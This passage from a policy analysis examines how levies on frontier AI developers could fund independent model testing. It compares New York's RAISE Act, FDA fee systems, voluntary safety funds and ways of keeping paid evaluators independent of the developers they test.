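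Public money also takes longer to arrive than money from a reserve, since a legislature usually has to vote on it. The American generic drug fee system has a reserve, which the FDA can build up by raising fees. Under the U.S. Code, the FDA can aim to hold ten weeks of operating costs in fiscal 2026 and 2027, and must reduce fees if it holds more than 12 weeks' worth. For a $60 million programme, a 12-week reserve would be $13.8 million. That would easily cover the shortfall if C, D or E did not pay, but not if B did not.

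The authority could also do less testing, which would be the worst option. It can't save much on the $36 million of shared costs in the middle of a year, so it would have to cut the $24 million it spends on testing individual models. Each test costs $2 million, so it would have to cancel nine of the 12. Even if B had withheld its four models, the authority would still be $10 million short and would have to cancel five of the remaining eight tests, which B's competitors had paid for.

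A sensible law would use the reserve first and then add any remaining shortfall to the next year's bills. If B eventually paid, the money should go back, with interest, to whoever covered the shortfall. If the other four had covered the full $18 million, A would get back $15.4 million, C $1.5 million, D about $770,000 and E about $260,000.

### Whether silence is cheaper in New York

Suppose a company owes New York $2 million under the RAISE Act, a high figure for an office as small as DIGIT, and decides not to register. At $1,000 a day, the penalty for not filing comes to $365,000 for a year. DIGIT can also collect an amount equal to the assessment owed. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* can be read to mean either the original $2 million or another $2 million on top of it.

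If it means the original bill, a company that DIGIT catches after a year pays $2,365,000. A company that registers pays $2 million for certain. Staying silent is therefore cheaper on average if the chance of detection, p, satisfies

p × $2,365,000 < $2,000,000

which is true for any chance below about 85%. If the amount comes on top of the original bill, the company risks $4,365,000 and the figure falls to about 46%.

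The daily penalty does not depend on the size of the levy bill, so it deters companies with small bills much more than those with large ones. The table gives the chance of detection below which staying unregistered for a year costs less than paying the levy.

| Company's share of the bill | If the amount is the original bill | If the amount comes on top |
|---|---|---|
| $300,000 | 45% | 31% |
| $2 million | 85% | 46% |
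| $10 million | 96% | 49% |

The risk of staying silent depends on the chance that DIGIT ever discovers the company, not just the chance that it does so within the year. A 30% chance each year amounts to a 66% chance within three years. If DIGIT can bill for past years, which is unclear from the Act, those odds would make silence a bad bet under the stricter reading of the penalty but still a good one under the milder reading.

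A company that registers but does not pay will be noticed, but it may still gain by not paying on time, because it avoids the daily penalty. If the other penalty only requires the company to pay the original bill, paying the $2 million one year late saves it $100,000 at an interest rate of 5%. Section 1428 mentions "fees, and costs" but not interest, so DIGIT would be wise to address late payment in its rules.

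### What the calculation leaves out

In addition to the penalties in section 1428, the Act bars a developer that neither registers nor pays from operating its models in New York. If a developer with annual revenue of $30 billion earned 5% of it in the state, it would lose about $4.1 million in revenue each day under a court order to stop operating there, more than the $2 million levy.

The Act does not explain how to enforce the ban. The attorney general may be able to seek a court order under a general New York law against persistent illegality in business. But a judge might hesitate to cut off millions of users over an unpaid bill, especially if, once the case began, the company offered to pay.

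If the missing disclosure statement counted as a document the Act requires, the attorney general could also seek penalties. The maximum of $1 million for a first violation would lower the break-even chance of detection from 85% to 59%, or from 46% to 37%. A company that wanted to hide its status entirely would also have to leave its safety framework unpublished, and this second violation could add up to $3 million, lowering the figures to 31% and 24%. The attorney general would have to win the case to collect any penalty, and the amount could be below the maximum. A company that files everything and withholds only the payment avoids the risk of these penalties.

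This analysis omits some factors that make not registering more attractive. A company that does not register also avoids the cost of writing reports and answering officials' questions, which could exceed its share of the levy. DIGIT "may" impose penalties but does not have to, and a new office might settle for the original bill to avoid a long dispute.

This matters little for the best-known developers, such as OpenAI and Google, which are widely known to build frontier models and earn far more than $500 million. People would notice within days if they were missing from DIGIT's published list, and the embarrassment would hurt them more than the payment. The company most likely to stay silent is a large one whose main business is not AI. For example, a trading firm with $2 billion in revenue might train a model above the compute threshold in New York and use it only for its own trades. The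 Act counts all of the firm's revenue, so the firm would be a large frontier developer, but outsiders might never hear about the model. DIGIT's chance of finding it could be far below 46%.

To deter such a company, the penalty has to grow as the chance of detection falls. On top of the original bill, it must be at least

bill × (1 − p) ÷ p

The penalty has to equal the bill if the chance of detection is 50%, three times the bill if it is 25%, and nine times if it is 10%. For the trading firm, with a $2 million bill and a 10% chance of detection, the penalty would have to be $18 million, or about $49,000 a day for a year. The EPA's maximum daily penalty for chemical manufacturers that hide is much closer to that figure than New York's is. Better detection would achieve the same result with a smaller penalty. If DIGIT asked cloud companies about their largest customers and raised its chance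 of finding the firm to 50%, a $2 million penalty would be enough.

### Generic drugs: losing the right to sell

Under American law, makers of generic drugs that fail to register or pay face a penalty worse than a fine. In 2012 Congress created fees to fund faster reviews of generic drugs, including fees on factories. The FDA did not have a reliable list of the factories, many of which are abroad, so the law requires their owners to identify themselves every year by 1 June for the fiscal year that starts in October.

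The number of factories on the list affects what each one owes because the law fixes the total. For fiscal 2023, it set the total at $582.5 million, with 20%, or $116.5 million, to come from factories that make finished generic drugs. Contract manufacturers and foreign factories pay different rates, but if every factory paid the same, 400 factories would each owe about $291,000. If only 320 registered, each would owe about $364,000. Something similar may have happened in the first year. Citeline's *GDUFA* reported that some fees were higher than expected because fewer plants had registered than the FDA anticipated. But the industry thought the count was accurate, so the FDA may have overestimated the number of plants.

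If a factory does not identify itself to the FDA, every generic drug or ingredient made there is legally misbranded, as is every finished drug that contains one of those ingredients. Companies cannot legally ship misbranded drugs between states or import them. The FDA can have them seized, stop them at the border or seek an injunction, according to the FDA's *Self-Identification of Generic Drug Facilities, Sites, and Organizations* (2016), and those responsible can face prosecution.

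Laboratories that only test generic drugs must also identify themselves to the FDA, but they pay no factory fee, and the law sets no explicit penalty if they fail to do so. The FDA warns that it may be more likely to inspect laboratories that don't identify themselves, and that it will not hurry to complete those inspections. This could delay approval of their customers' drugs.

Under the law, once a factory's fee is 20 days late, the FDA puts the factory on a public arrears list and refuses new applications from the owner and its affiliates. If another company's application names that factory, the FDA notifies the applicant and refuses the application unless someone pays within another 20 days. The factory's products also count as misbranded until the owner pays or every application stops naming the factory. After 30 days, the unpaid fee becomes a debt that the federal government can collect.

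Under the rules, a drug company that buys an ingredient from a factory with overdue fees can lose its own application, so it has a reason to demand proof of payment. The FDA's *GDUFA Facility Arrears List* (2026) therefore encourages companies to check with their business partners.

### How well the threat works

Payment was poor at first. About 24% of the factory fees were unpaid after six months, according to Pink Sheet's *GDUFA Launch Pains*. Pink Sheet's *GDUFA Grace Period For Facility Fees Appears To Be Over* reported that more than 100 factories then failed to pay on time for fiscal 2014, and more than 40 still owed the previous year's fee.

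The FDA began sending warnings to individual companies, including one that owed $688,258 for three years, according to FDAnews' *FDA Cracks Down on Firms Failing to Pay GDUFA Fees*. GaBI Online's *FDA names and shames firms for failing to pay generics fees* reported that the agency threatened another company, Amanta, with an import alert that would have kept its drugs out of the United States.

The FDA's arrears list of 17 November 2026 has 82 factories. Just over 50 of them owed only the fee due on 1 October, so many may just be late. That is a small problem for a system in its fifteenth fiscal year, but the list still includes Sharon Bio-medicine, an Indian manufacturer that has owed its fees since fiscal 2013. The list also leaves out some debts, because the FDA moves a factory to a separate list when companies stop naming it in their applications, even though the owner still owes the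 money.

Over-the-counter drugs are a less encouraging comparison. Their makers have owed similar fees since 2020, and if a factory does not pay, its products also count as misbranded. Yet Snow (2025) found in *The OTC Fee Fallout* that the arrears list had 1,377 entries in June 2025, while the FDA expected only 1,134 companies to pay that year. The figures are not directly comparable, because the list covers five years and includes companies that made hand sanitiser during the pandemic and then left the market without cancelling their registration. But Snow, a lawyer who writes about the FDA, had not seen any warning letters based only on non-payment.

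The difference is probably largely due to how often companies need something from the FDA. Generic manufacturers need approval for each new drug, so the FDA can hold up their future products without going to court. Most over-the-counter drugs can go on sale without individual approval if they follow the FDA's published conditions. A company that never plans to request a change to those conditions loses little if the FDA refuses to consider one. The misbranding rule affects such a company only if officials enforce it.

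An AI authority would have more leverage over developers that do not pay if the law required testing before release. It could refuse to test a model until the developer had paid, and the developer could not release the model until it was tested. If testing were voluntary, the same refusal would suit a developer that wanted to avoid the test.

A harsher penalty would be to treat an unregistered developer's models as illegal products. Cloud companies and businesses that build on those models would check the published list, just as drug companies check their suppliers. But a hospital that relied on one of the models could lose it overnight because the developer had not paid, and officials would be reluctant to let that happen. They would be more likely to enforce a penalty that applied only to new models and new customers. The generic-drug law's treatment of affiliates is also worth copying,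 since otherwise a developer could release its next model through a subsidiary with no debts.

### Developers that owe nothing

The formula excludes companies below the thresholds, so they leave no share unpaid, but testing their models still adds to the cost. Legislators may accept this or lower the thresholds.

Companies can also avoid a charge legally by changing their behaviour. Pink Sheet reported that generic manufacturers avoided a fee on one kind of application by filing another kind that was free. The FDA had to revise its estimates, and other fees went up. AI developers might similarly describe a new model as an update if updates were cheaper. Fines would not help, because nobody would have broken a rule. The authority would have to adjust its charges once it noticed the pattern.

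A foreign developer that sells subscriptions in New York owes the assessment like any other developer, and the state can pursue its customers' payments or its American affiliates. An open-weight developer with no American business might also owe the assessment if it met the revenue threshold, because making a model available for New Yorkers to download probably counts as deploying it. But if it didn't pay, New York would have nothing to seize. Laws in other places may not cover such a developer at all.

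The FDA can stop foreign factories' drugs at the border. In one summer it added four Chinese and Indian companies to a list of those barred from shipping to the United States, according to RAPS's *FDA finalizes guidance on generic drug facility*. Model weights do not pass through customs, and a developer could not recall them once thousands of people had downloaded them.

The authority could instead charge American companies that host the model for paying customers. This works best when a few large cloud companies earn most of the hosting revenue. Suppose American companies take in $2 billion a year from hosting a foreign open-weight model. If the authority added that to the five developers' $100 billion in revenue, the hosts would owe about $1.2 million of the $60 million bill. That would not cover one $2 million test, but the hosts would no longer be fully exempt from a levy their competitors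 pay. The charge should not extend to people who run the model on their own computers, because finding them would cost more than they owed.

Some models will bring in no levy, and general taxes should pay for testing them. If the levy covered three such tests at $2 million each, developer A would pay $3.6 million of the $6 million total.

### Later entrants and old tests

The EPA does not charge late entrants for a chemical's evaluation. In its *Response to Public Comments on the Proposed Rule*, the agency said it did not intend to stop companies that paid from seeking reimbursement from new entrants or from companies that had illegally failed to identify themselves. But this helps them little without a law that entitles them to the money.

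Two American laws do create such a right, though for test data instead of evaluation fees. Section 4 of the Toxic Substances Control Act lets the EPA order companies to test a chemical. A company that would otherwise have to repeat a test can ask for an exemption and use the existing results, but it must then fairly reimburse the company that submitted them. If the two cannot agree on the amount, the EPA can set it, taking account of their market shares and the effect on competition. The right to reimbursement lasts for five years after the results are submitted, or for as long as the test took if that is longer.

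Pesticide law is stricter. A company must register a pesticide with the EPA before selling it and support the application with safety studies. For the first ten years after registering a new active ingredient, the company can normally stop others from relying on its studies. For 15 years after a company submits a study, any competitor that relies on it must offer to pay that company. If the two have not agreed on terms after 90 days, either can demand binding arbitration. The competitor may begin selling before the arbitrator decides, but the EPA must cancel the competitor's registration if the competitor refuses to take part or to pay. The Supreme Court upheld the use of arbitration in *Thomas v. Union Carbide Agricultural Products Co.* in 1985.

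Both laws avoid duplicate tests and require the second company to pay for the results it uses. The pesticide system has the better sanction, because the second company needs a registration to stay in business. But the system can also lead to long disputes over what a fair share of the cost is, because the law gives arbitrators no formula.

In AI testing, reimbursement would make sense only for shared costs, such as test suites that a newcomer to the frontier can also use.

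Suppose the five developers pay $20 million for a test suite that should last five years, splitting the cost in proportion to revenue. Two years later a sixth company, F, reaches the frontier with revenue of $25 billion, which is 20% of the new total of $125 billion. The suite has three-fifths of its life left, so it is worth $12 million. F should pay 20% of that, or $2.4 million, and A should receive 60% of F's payment, or $1.44 million.

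The authority could reach the same result without reimbursements or an arbitrator by borrowing the $20 million and charging developers $4 million a year for five years. F would then owe 20% of the last three payments, which is also $2.4 million (ignoring interest). But the authority would have to write off the remaining cost if the suite became useless early. For a suite that lasts only a year, charging the whole cost at once would be simplest, though newcomers would benefit a little from old work.

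### Whether developers would pay without a levy

Compulsion would be unnecessary if developers voluntarily paid for enough testing. In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), the economist Mancur Olson argued that large groups rarely provide a shared good without compulsion or a private reward for contributing, because no member's contribution makes a noticeable difference. He argued that a small group may provide one, particularly if one member gains so much that it would rather pay the whole cost than go without.

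Frontier developers are a small group of very unequal companies, so Olson's argument fits them quite well. In the first example of free-riding, five equal developers each gained $4 million from a $10 million test suite, and none would build it alone. If the same $20 million benefit were split in proportion to the revenues of A to E, A would gain $12 million. A would then build the suite alone for a net gain of $2 million, and the other four would get $8 million in benefits without paying, a pattern Olson called the exploitation of the great by the small.

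But A would stop funding tests too early. Suppose an extra set of tests costs $5 million and is worth $7 million to the five companies together. A's 60% of the benefit is $4.2 million, so A would not pay for the tests even though the group would gain from them. The shortfall grows if the tests also protect the public, because A has no reason to count benefits to people outside the group. A small group can therefore fund tests voluntarily, but it will usually fund fewer than it should.

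The AI Safety Fund is the closest thing developers have to a voluntary levy. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, launched it in October 2023. The four companies, the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, the David and Lucile Packard Foundation, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn together committed more than $10 million. The forum's *Announcing Chris Meserole as Executive Director and the New AI Safety Fund* gave only the combined total, so outsiders cannot tell how much the companies gave. The fund's main purpose was to develop new evaluations and ways of attacking models to expose their weaknesses.

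The Meridian Institute, a nonprofit, ran the fund at first, with advice from a committee that included independent experts and people from AI companies. The fund made its first grants in 2024. In June 2025 the institute announced that it was closing, and the Frontier Model Forum took over the fund. The Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*, published that December, names 11 recipients of more than $5 million in grants, chosen from over 100 proposals. They include Apollo Research, for work on detecting AI agents that scheme against their users or developers, and SecureBio, for tests of whether agents could carry out tasks that enable large-scale harm. The Forum plans to spend the remaining money on narrow research projects and has not announced a regular contribution to replace it.

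Amazon and Meta joined the Frontier Model Forum after it started, but the Forum's *AI Safety Fund* does not name them among the fund's supporters. The Forum's *Membership* does not list xAI as a member. All three companies can use any evaluation methods that the fund's recipients publish. The Forum can more easily collect the membership fees that cover its running costs than contributions to the fund, because it can deny membership to a company that does not pay but cannot easily stop anyone from benefiting from published research.

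The fund is evidence for Olson's view that a few large companies may voluntarily pay for a shared good, though it is a weaker example because philanthropists also contributed. It also fits his prediction that too little of the good will be provided. In total, the fund raised about as much as the underfunded federal testing center receives in one year. The money went to research on better testing methods, which may take years to improve the tests evaluators use, and no developer had to submit a model for testing in return.

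## Who holds the money and chooses the evaluator

A body that pays for safety tests has to decide who examines each company's model. The AI Safety Fund does not have to make that decision because it gives grants for research on testing. Even if the money comes from a levy, whoever can select and replace an evaluator may influence what it reports.

| Arrangement | Who selects the evaluator | Who pays | Who can end the relationship |
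|---|---|---|---|
| Each developer hires its own evaluator | The developer | The developer | The developer, by not renewing the contract |
| Pooled fund | The fund | All contributing developers, through the fund | The fund, though a developer can leave if contributions are voluntary |
| Public agency with a levy | The agency, which uses its own staff or hires contractors | All listed developers, through the levy | The legislature, or the officials who run the agency |

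### When developers hire their own evaluators

A developer that hires its own evaluator can choose one that already knows its systems, or one it expects to be lenient. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) gives the example of Arthur Andersen, which earned millions of dollars in consulting fees from the energy company Enron while auditing its accounts, and ignored signs of fraud. The paper also notes that evaluators can have less obvious ties to AI companies. Some will have worked for a developer and still own shares they cannot yet sell, and others may hope to work for one later.

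Suppose an evaluator makes a profit of $500,000 a year from one developer and expects to keep the contract for another four years. If a critical report raises the chance of losing the contract by 30 percentage points, honesty costs the evaluator $600,000 on average. An authority could respond by repeating 20% of all tests and banning any evaluator that had hidden a problem. If a ban would cost this evaluator $2 million in profit, leniency costs it $400,000 on average and is still more profitable than honesty. To make honesty more profitable, the authority would have to repeat more than 30% of the tests or take away the developer's power to end the contract.

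Many evaluators care about more than profit. But if developers can choose among them, the strict ones may get less work.

### Audits in Illinois and the FRONTIER Act

American legislators have mostly let developers hire their own auditors and regulated the terms of the contract. A new Illinois law, SB 315, requires the large frontier developers it covers to hire an independent auditor every year from 1 January 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The auditor checks whether the developer complies with the law's requirements for its safety framework. The developer may pay the auditor but may not make the payment depend on the results, and neither may have a financial interest in the other, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*.

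Under these rules, a developer cannot offer $2 million for a good report and $1 million for a bad one, but it can still pay $2 million for a bad report and hire a different evaluator the following year.

Starting in 2027, Illinois will also charge developers a fee when they file a disclosure statement with the state's emergency management agency, according to a summary by Carahsoft, a company that sells technology to governments. The summary links the fee to the statement, not to the audits.

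The FRONTIER Act, the bill in Congress, has similar rules on payment but would require two kinds of examination. A large frontier developer would have to hire an auditor each year to check whether it followed its own safety framework. A developer in the bill's higher tier, for very large companies, would also have to retain an independent verification organisation (IVO) licensed by the Commerce Department. The IVO would judge whether the framework itself was good enough, since a developer could follow a weak framework and still pass the audit.

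The text from the U.S. House of Representatives bans payment by results for the auditor. Its section on IVOs has no such ban and does not specify who pays them, though presumably the developer would, because it retains them. The section also does not restrict a developer from replacing one IVO with another. The Commerce Department could fill these gaps, since the bill requires it to write rules on conflicts of interest and to make IVOs disclose their funding sources.

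The bill relies mainly on the licence to keep IVOs honest. An applicant must show that it is independent of the AI industry. An IVO must lose its licence if a model it verified does not adequately limit catastrophic risks, unless it identified the problem and recommended an adequate remedy that the developer did not carry out. This gives IVOs a strong reason to report problems, but a serious failure may not be discovered for years, if ever. The bill also protects licensed IVOs from lawsuits over catastrophic harm, except for deaths and serious injuries caused by wilful misconduct, so a careless IVO would risk its licence but would not have to compensate the victims.

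Other provisions would help regardless of who paid the IVO. The IVO would send its reports to the department and the developer at the same time, at least every six months, so the developer could not hold back an unfavourable one. The developer would have to provide timely access to the records, staff and systems needed for the assessment, and the IVO would have to report any limits on that access. The Government Accountability Office would report every year on whether IVOs were independent of the industry, which suggests that the bill's drafters do not take this for granted.

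Germer (2026), in *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI*, called the bill a meaningful step but argued that oversight would begin too late without truly independent verification and records made as events happen. The bill does not require an IVO to test every model before release. A developer must publish a report on a new model by the time of deployment, but the report only has to state how much outsiders took part in the assessment.

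The registration fee is the only compulsory charge in the bill. A developer that did not pay it would face a penalty of $10,000 a day, ten times New York's daily penalty for failing to file.

LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) shows that the House referred the bill to committee on 23 July. It had 11 cosponsors by mid-November, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). Lau, Frame and colleagues' *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026) cites a Politico report that Representative Lori Trahan, the bill's Democratic co-author, has been reworking it and may go ahead without Obernolte, her Republican partner. If Congress does not pass the bill before new members take office in January, a member will have to reintroduce it.

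The July text would override state laws that impose new obligations on developers for third-party audits, probably including the Illinois law under which audits are due to begin in 2028. Trahan's version would reportedly override only state laws that are less strict.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence on who should choose and pay an evaluator comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. The state required highly polluting factories to hire a private auditor each year to measure their emissions and report to the regulator. Each factory chose its auditor and negotiated the price, much as an AI developer would under the FRONTIER Act.

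In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) tested an alternative over two years with Gujarat's pollution regulator. They randomly placed about half of 473 factories around Ahmedabad and Surat in a new system, while the others kept hiring their own auditors.

In the new system, the researchers assigned auditors to factories at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central pool. Technicians from engineering colleges then repeated some of the auditors' measurements without warning. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were close to the technicians'.

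Under the ordinary system, auditors reported that about 7% of factories exceeded the legal limit for particulate pollution. Independent measurements showed that 59% did. Many of the false readings were just below the limit, a pattern that honest mistakes would not produce. Auditors in the new system were about 80% less likely to falsely report that a factory complied.

The factories' emissions also fell by 0.21 standard deviations compared with those of the other factories. This drop, about a fifth of the typical variation in emissions, was modest on average, but the factories that had polluted most accounted for much of it. They had the most to fear from an accurate report because the regulator tended to save its harshest penalties for extreme violations.

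Auditors who worked under both systems at the same time reported more truthfully when the researchers had assigned them than when the factory had hired them. The new system therefore did not succeed merely by attracting more honest auditors.

The researchers introduced random assignment, the fixed fee and repeat measurements together, so the experiment cannot show how much of the improvement came from random assignment. An AI authority that copied only one of these measures could see less improvement. For example, if it paid a fixed fee of $2 million per test without checking the work, an evaluator could spend $1.2 million on a superficial test and keep the other $800,000.

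Repeating an AI test will also be harder than measuring smoke from a chimney again, because two competent evaluators can get different results from the same model if they give it different tools or instructions. The authority could ask the first evaluator for its software and records, check the reported results, and then try a few different methods. In the earlier example of 12 models tested for $2 million each, fully repeating two or three tests would cost $4 million to $6 million a year, or 7% to 10% of the $60 million budget. Many repeats could be partial, which would cost less.

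### The AI Assessment Fund

Koivula and Tlaie have proposed a similar system for frontier AI. Developers would contribute to an AI Assessment Fund, which would select and pay the assessors, so no assessor would owe its contract to the company it examined.

They suggest that each company contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI development. They estimated that this would come to between $10 million and $50 million, because capital spending at the top companies ranged from $19 billion to $100 billion:

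0.0005 × $19 billion = $9.5 million

0.0005 × $100 billion = $50 million

They note that this is roughly what S&P 500 companies pay on average for financial audits. The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, could start the fund by bringing its founding members together and supplying the first money. Philanthropists could then add to it.

Capital spending has risen sharply since July 2025. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned to spend about $725 billion in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026*. A 0.05% levy on that spending would raise $362.5 million, or about $91 million per company on average. Amazon would owe $110 million on the $220 billion that Fortune reported in *Andy Jassy said Amazon will spend $220 billion this year* (2026).

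These figures are too high, because the proposal counts only spending on the development of general-purpose AI. The companies' total spending also includes Amazon's warehouses and the computers all four buy to run finished models and ordinary software for customers. If 30% of the total counted, the four would owe about $109 million. That is still well above the roughly $62 million that IFP's estimates imply for a full federal testing programme, which a rate of just under 0.03% would cover.

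Koivula and Tlaie chose a percentage so that the fund would grow with the industry. But testing costs depend on the number of models and the difficulty of the tests, and neither doubles when a company buys twice as many chips. A legislature that adopted the proposal as a levy should set the budget first and then calculate the rate.

Basing contributions on capital spending would also miss developers that rent their chips, and the companies that own those chips might not contribute for them either. Amazon, for example, could argue that it bought its chips for its cloud business and not to develop AI. If the fund accepted that argument, nobody would contribute for chips that a developer used to train a frontier model.

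An independent non-profit would run the fund, with advice from industry and civil society. This would reduce the antitrust risk of competitors pooling their money. Koivula and Tlaie cite the Meridian Institute's management of the AI Safety Fund as a precedent, though the developers' own forum took over that fund in 2025.

The non-profit would decide which assessors qualified, based on their record of finding weaknesses in models and on their own security. It would approve evaluation methods and update them as the technology changed. Assessors that worked with a single company would have to rotate after a set period, as auditors of companies listed in Britain do. Assessors could report interference through a protected channel, and companies that retaliated would face sanctions.

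It is unclear who would impose those sanctions, because the proposal relies on developers' voluntary commitment. A developer could not dismiss its assessor, but it could stop contributing or refuse access to its next model. If Amazon left in the 2026 example, the fund would lose 30% of the four companies' contributions, and the other contributors could do little about it. A compulsory levy would fix this weakness, and legislators could keep the rest of the design.

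### Assigning evaluators when there are few of them

The fund would also have far fewer evaluators to choose from than Gujarat had auditors. Suppose it has six approved evaluators, and a developer needs a test for biological weapons capabilities. If only four can run it and two of those have recently worked for the developer, two are left, and the developer has an even chance of guessing which it will get. Those two will also expect to meet the same developer again soon, and may not want a reputation for being difficult.

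A rule barring evaluators from selling other services to the developers they test would help, since an evaluator on a fixed fee could otherwise earn much more from the same developer as a consultant. Arthur Andersen had this conflict at Enron, where it was both auditor and consultant. But the rule would reduce the number of evaluators at first. METR and Apollo Research, two of the best known, have agreements with OpenAI for access to its internal systems. A fund that interpreted the rule strictly might have to bar them from testing OpenAI's models, even though their experience makes them unusually well qualified.

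Developers can also reasonably object to rotation, because each new evaluator must learn how the company's systems work, and every additional organisation with access to an unreleased model is another place from which someone could steal it. The fund could assign an evaluator for two or three years at a time and choose the next one at random. The evaluator would have time to learn the developer's systems but could not earn a longer assignment by pleasing the developer.

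In a small levy programme, taking the choice of evaluator away from the developer matters more than assigning evaluators at random. If only two evaluators can do a job, an official could alternate between them. The official should record the reasons for any departure from that order, because a developer may lobby for the evaluator it prefers.

### Testing by a public agency

A public agency that uses its own staff can avoid most of these problems and do work that requires secrecy. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* reports that Representative Josh Gottheimer considers outside evaluators useful but thinks they lack the capacity and security clearances to replace government reviews. In November 2026 he and Representative Mike Lawler introduced the American AI Security Act, which would require developers to give the National Security Agency access to certain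 models before release. The article doesn't mention any charge on developers to pay for the reviews.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), a draft bill that Obernolte and Trahan published in June, came closer to creating a levy. Baeza Garcia (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* that the FRONTIER Act grew out of this broader draft. The draft would establish the federal testing center in law and let its director charge "reasonable fees" to IVOs and to large frontier developers, which it defines as those with annual revenue above $500 million. The fees could recover the center's costs under the sections on transparency, independent verification and the center's own duties. Those duties include evaluating AI systems, so developers could have to pay for tests of models.

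The draft has several features of a well-designed levy. The fees could not exceed the center's costs, and the director would have to set them through a public rulemaking. The money would go into a separate Treasury account, which the center could draw on without an annual vote in Congress.

But the draft does not require the director to charge the fees (the word is "may"), and it has no formula for dividing them among developers. The center's duties also include evaluating foreign competitors' systems and studying how widely they are used, so American developers might have to pay for tests of Chinese models.

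The draft would also authorise $100 million a year from the ordinary budget for fiscal 2027 to 2029, without explaining how this fits with the fees. If the center cost $100 million and Congress provided $40 million, developers could reasonably cover the other $60 million. But read literally, the cap limits the fees to the center's costs without deducting public money, so the center might be able to collect $100 million in fees even in a year when Congress had provided the full amount. Adding one sentence to the law could prevent this.

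Another clause would bar any level of government from regulating companies with information they gave the center. That might encourage developers to cooperate, but it would also limit what officials could do about a dangerous model after developers had paid to have it tested.

When Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act in July, it did not include the general fee. It kept only the much narrower charge for registration.

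ControlAI's *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, a policy brief by an advocacy group, goes much further, proposing an independent regulator that would license companies to train models using more than 10^25 operations. A bipartisan commission would lead it, and fees from the companies it regulates could fund it. ControlAI expects this to align incentives and produce prompt decisions, and describes the FDA's approach to industry partnership as "proven".

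Leading developers have been less specific about who should pay. OpenAI has asked policymakers to increase the federal center's funding and has proposed a law that would have the center evaluate models before release. Under the White House accord, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta have also agreed to hire outside auditors. None of these positions commits a developer to paying into a fund that would choose its evaluator.

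### What drug companies' fees did to the FDA

The FDA's experience supports ControlAI's claim about prompt decisions, but the FDA's fees came with deadlines. In 1992 Congress let the agency charge companies that applied to sell new drugs, because reviews were slow and the FDA could not afford enough staff. In return, the agency agreed to finish most reviews within a set time, now generally ten months for a standard application and six for an urgent one. Reviews became much faster.

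*Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn, 2008) found that the FDA approved an unusual number of drugs just before its deadlines. Compared with drugs approved at other times, those approved in the last two months before a deadline had 5.5 times the odds of later being withdrawn for safety reasons and 4.4 times the odds of later receiving the FDA's most serious warning. If 2% of the drugs approved at other times were withdrawn, for example, about 10% of those approved just before a deadline would be.

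The likely explanation is that reviewers who were running out of time approved some drugs before resolving their doubts. But few drugs are ever withdrawn, so the estimate is imprecise. The study's 95% confidence interval for withdrawals ran from 1.3 to 27.8, so the effect could be small or very large.

FDA officials replied in the same journal that the study contained errors and that its conclusions were not supported by the agency's own data. Carpenter and colleagues corrected their data and still found more safety problems among the drugs approved just before deadlines. Carpenter and different colleagues reached a similar conclusion in *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (2012), using more data and additional measures of safety.

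Other studies looked at the whole fee programme instead of the weeks before a deadline. *Industry Funding of the FDA* (Berndt et al., 2005) found no significant difference in the share of drugs withdrawn before and after the fees began. *Cost-Benefit Analysis of the FDA* (Philipson et al., 2008) estimated that faster access to drugs had saved between 140,000 and 310,000 years of life. Even if the fees caused all the harm from drugs that were later withdrawn, the estimated loss was at most about 56,000 years.

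Both sets of findings could be right. Extra reviewers may have made most decisions faster without making them worse, while the deadlines made a few worse. The research is therefore stronger evidence against strict deadlines than against fees.

An AI levy does not have to include deadlines, but developers will probably ask for them in return for their money, as drug companies did. Legislators could set a target and let the evaluator take longer if it published its reasons. Gottheimer's bill would instead give the government 30 days, extendable by another 30, and generally let the developer release its model if the review was unfinished. Evaluators might drop the slowest tests to meet a deadline, though they would not have to approve a model they had doubts about.

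### Dependence on the companies that pay

Critics of levies argue that an agency funded by an industry will come to treat the industry as its customer. In the United States, for example, banks pay their regulators' costs, and for many years some could switch regulators by changing their type of licence. Washington Mutual was the largest bank regulated by the Office of Thrift Supervision and supplied 12% to 15% of its revenue, according to a Senate investigation, *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis* (2011). The office repeatedly found serious problems at the bank but did little to make it fix them before it failed in 2008. The fees may not have been the main reason, but the office would have lost that revenue if the bank had switched regulators.

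The richest AI developer could be even more important to a testing authority's budget. In the earlier example, A paid $29.6 million of the $60 million budget, or 49%, under the formula that combined revenue with a charge for each model. But if A disliked a test result, it could not move to another authority or withhold its payment. If it left the levy lawfully, its competitors would cover most of its share. A compulsory levy therefore gives a single company much less power over its evaluator than a contract does.

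The companies have more power as a group when the law comes up for renewal. Congress renews the drug fees every five years, after the FDA has negotiated its performance goals with the industry. The FDA must also consult patients and the public, but the industry's fees now provide roughly two-thirds of the money for its human drug programme, so it cannot easily reject the industry's requests and risk losing that money.

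An AI law could keep evaluators out of negotiations over money. The treasury could collect the levy, and the legislature could set the total for three or four years at a time after advice from an independent auditor. Developers could comment on the budget in public like everyone else. They would still lobby legislators, but they could not offer evaluators a larger budget in return for faster or easier tests.

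Staff need similar protection. An evaluator who hopes to work for a developer may be lenient with it, regardless of who pays the evaluator's salary. The law could make senior staff wait a year before joining a company they have tested, although this would make it harder for the authority to compete with the industry for scarce experts.

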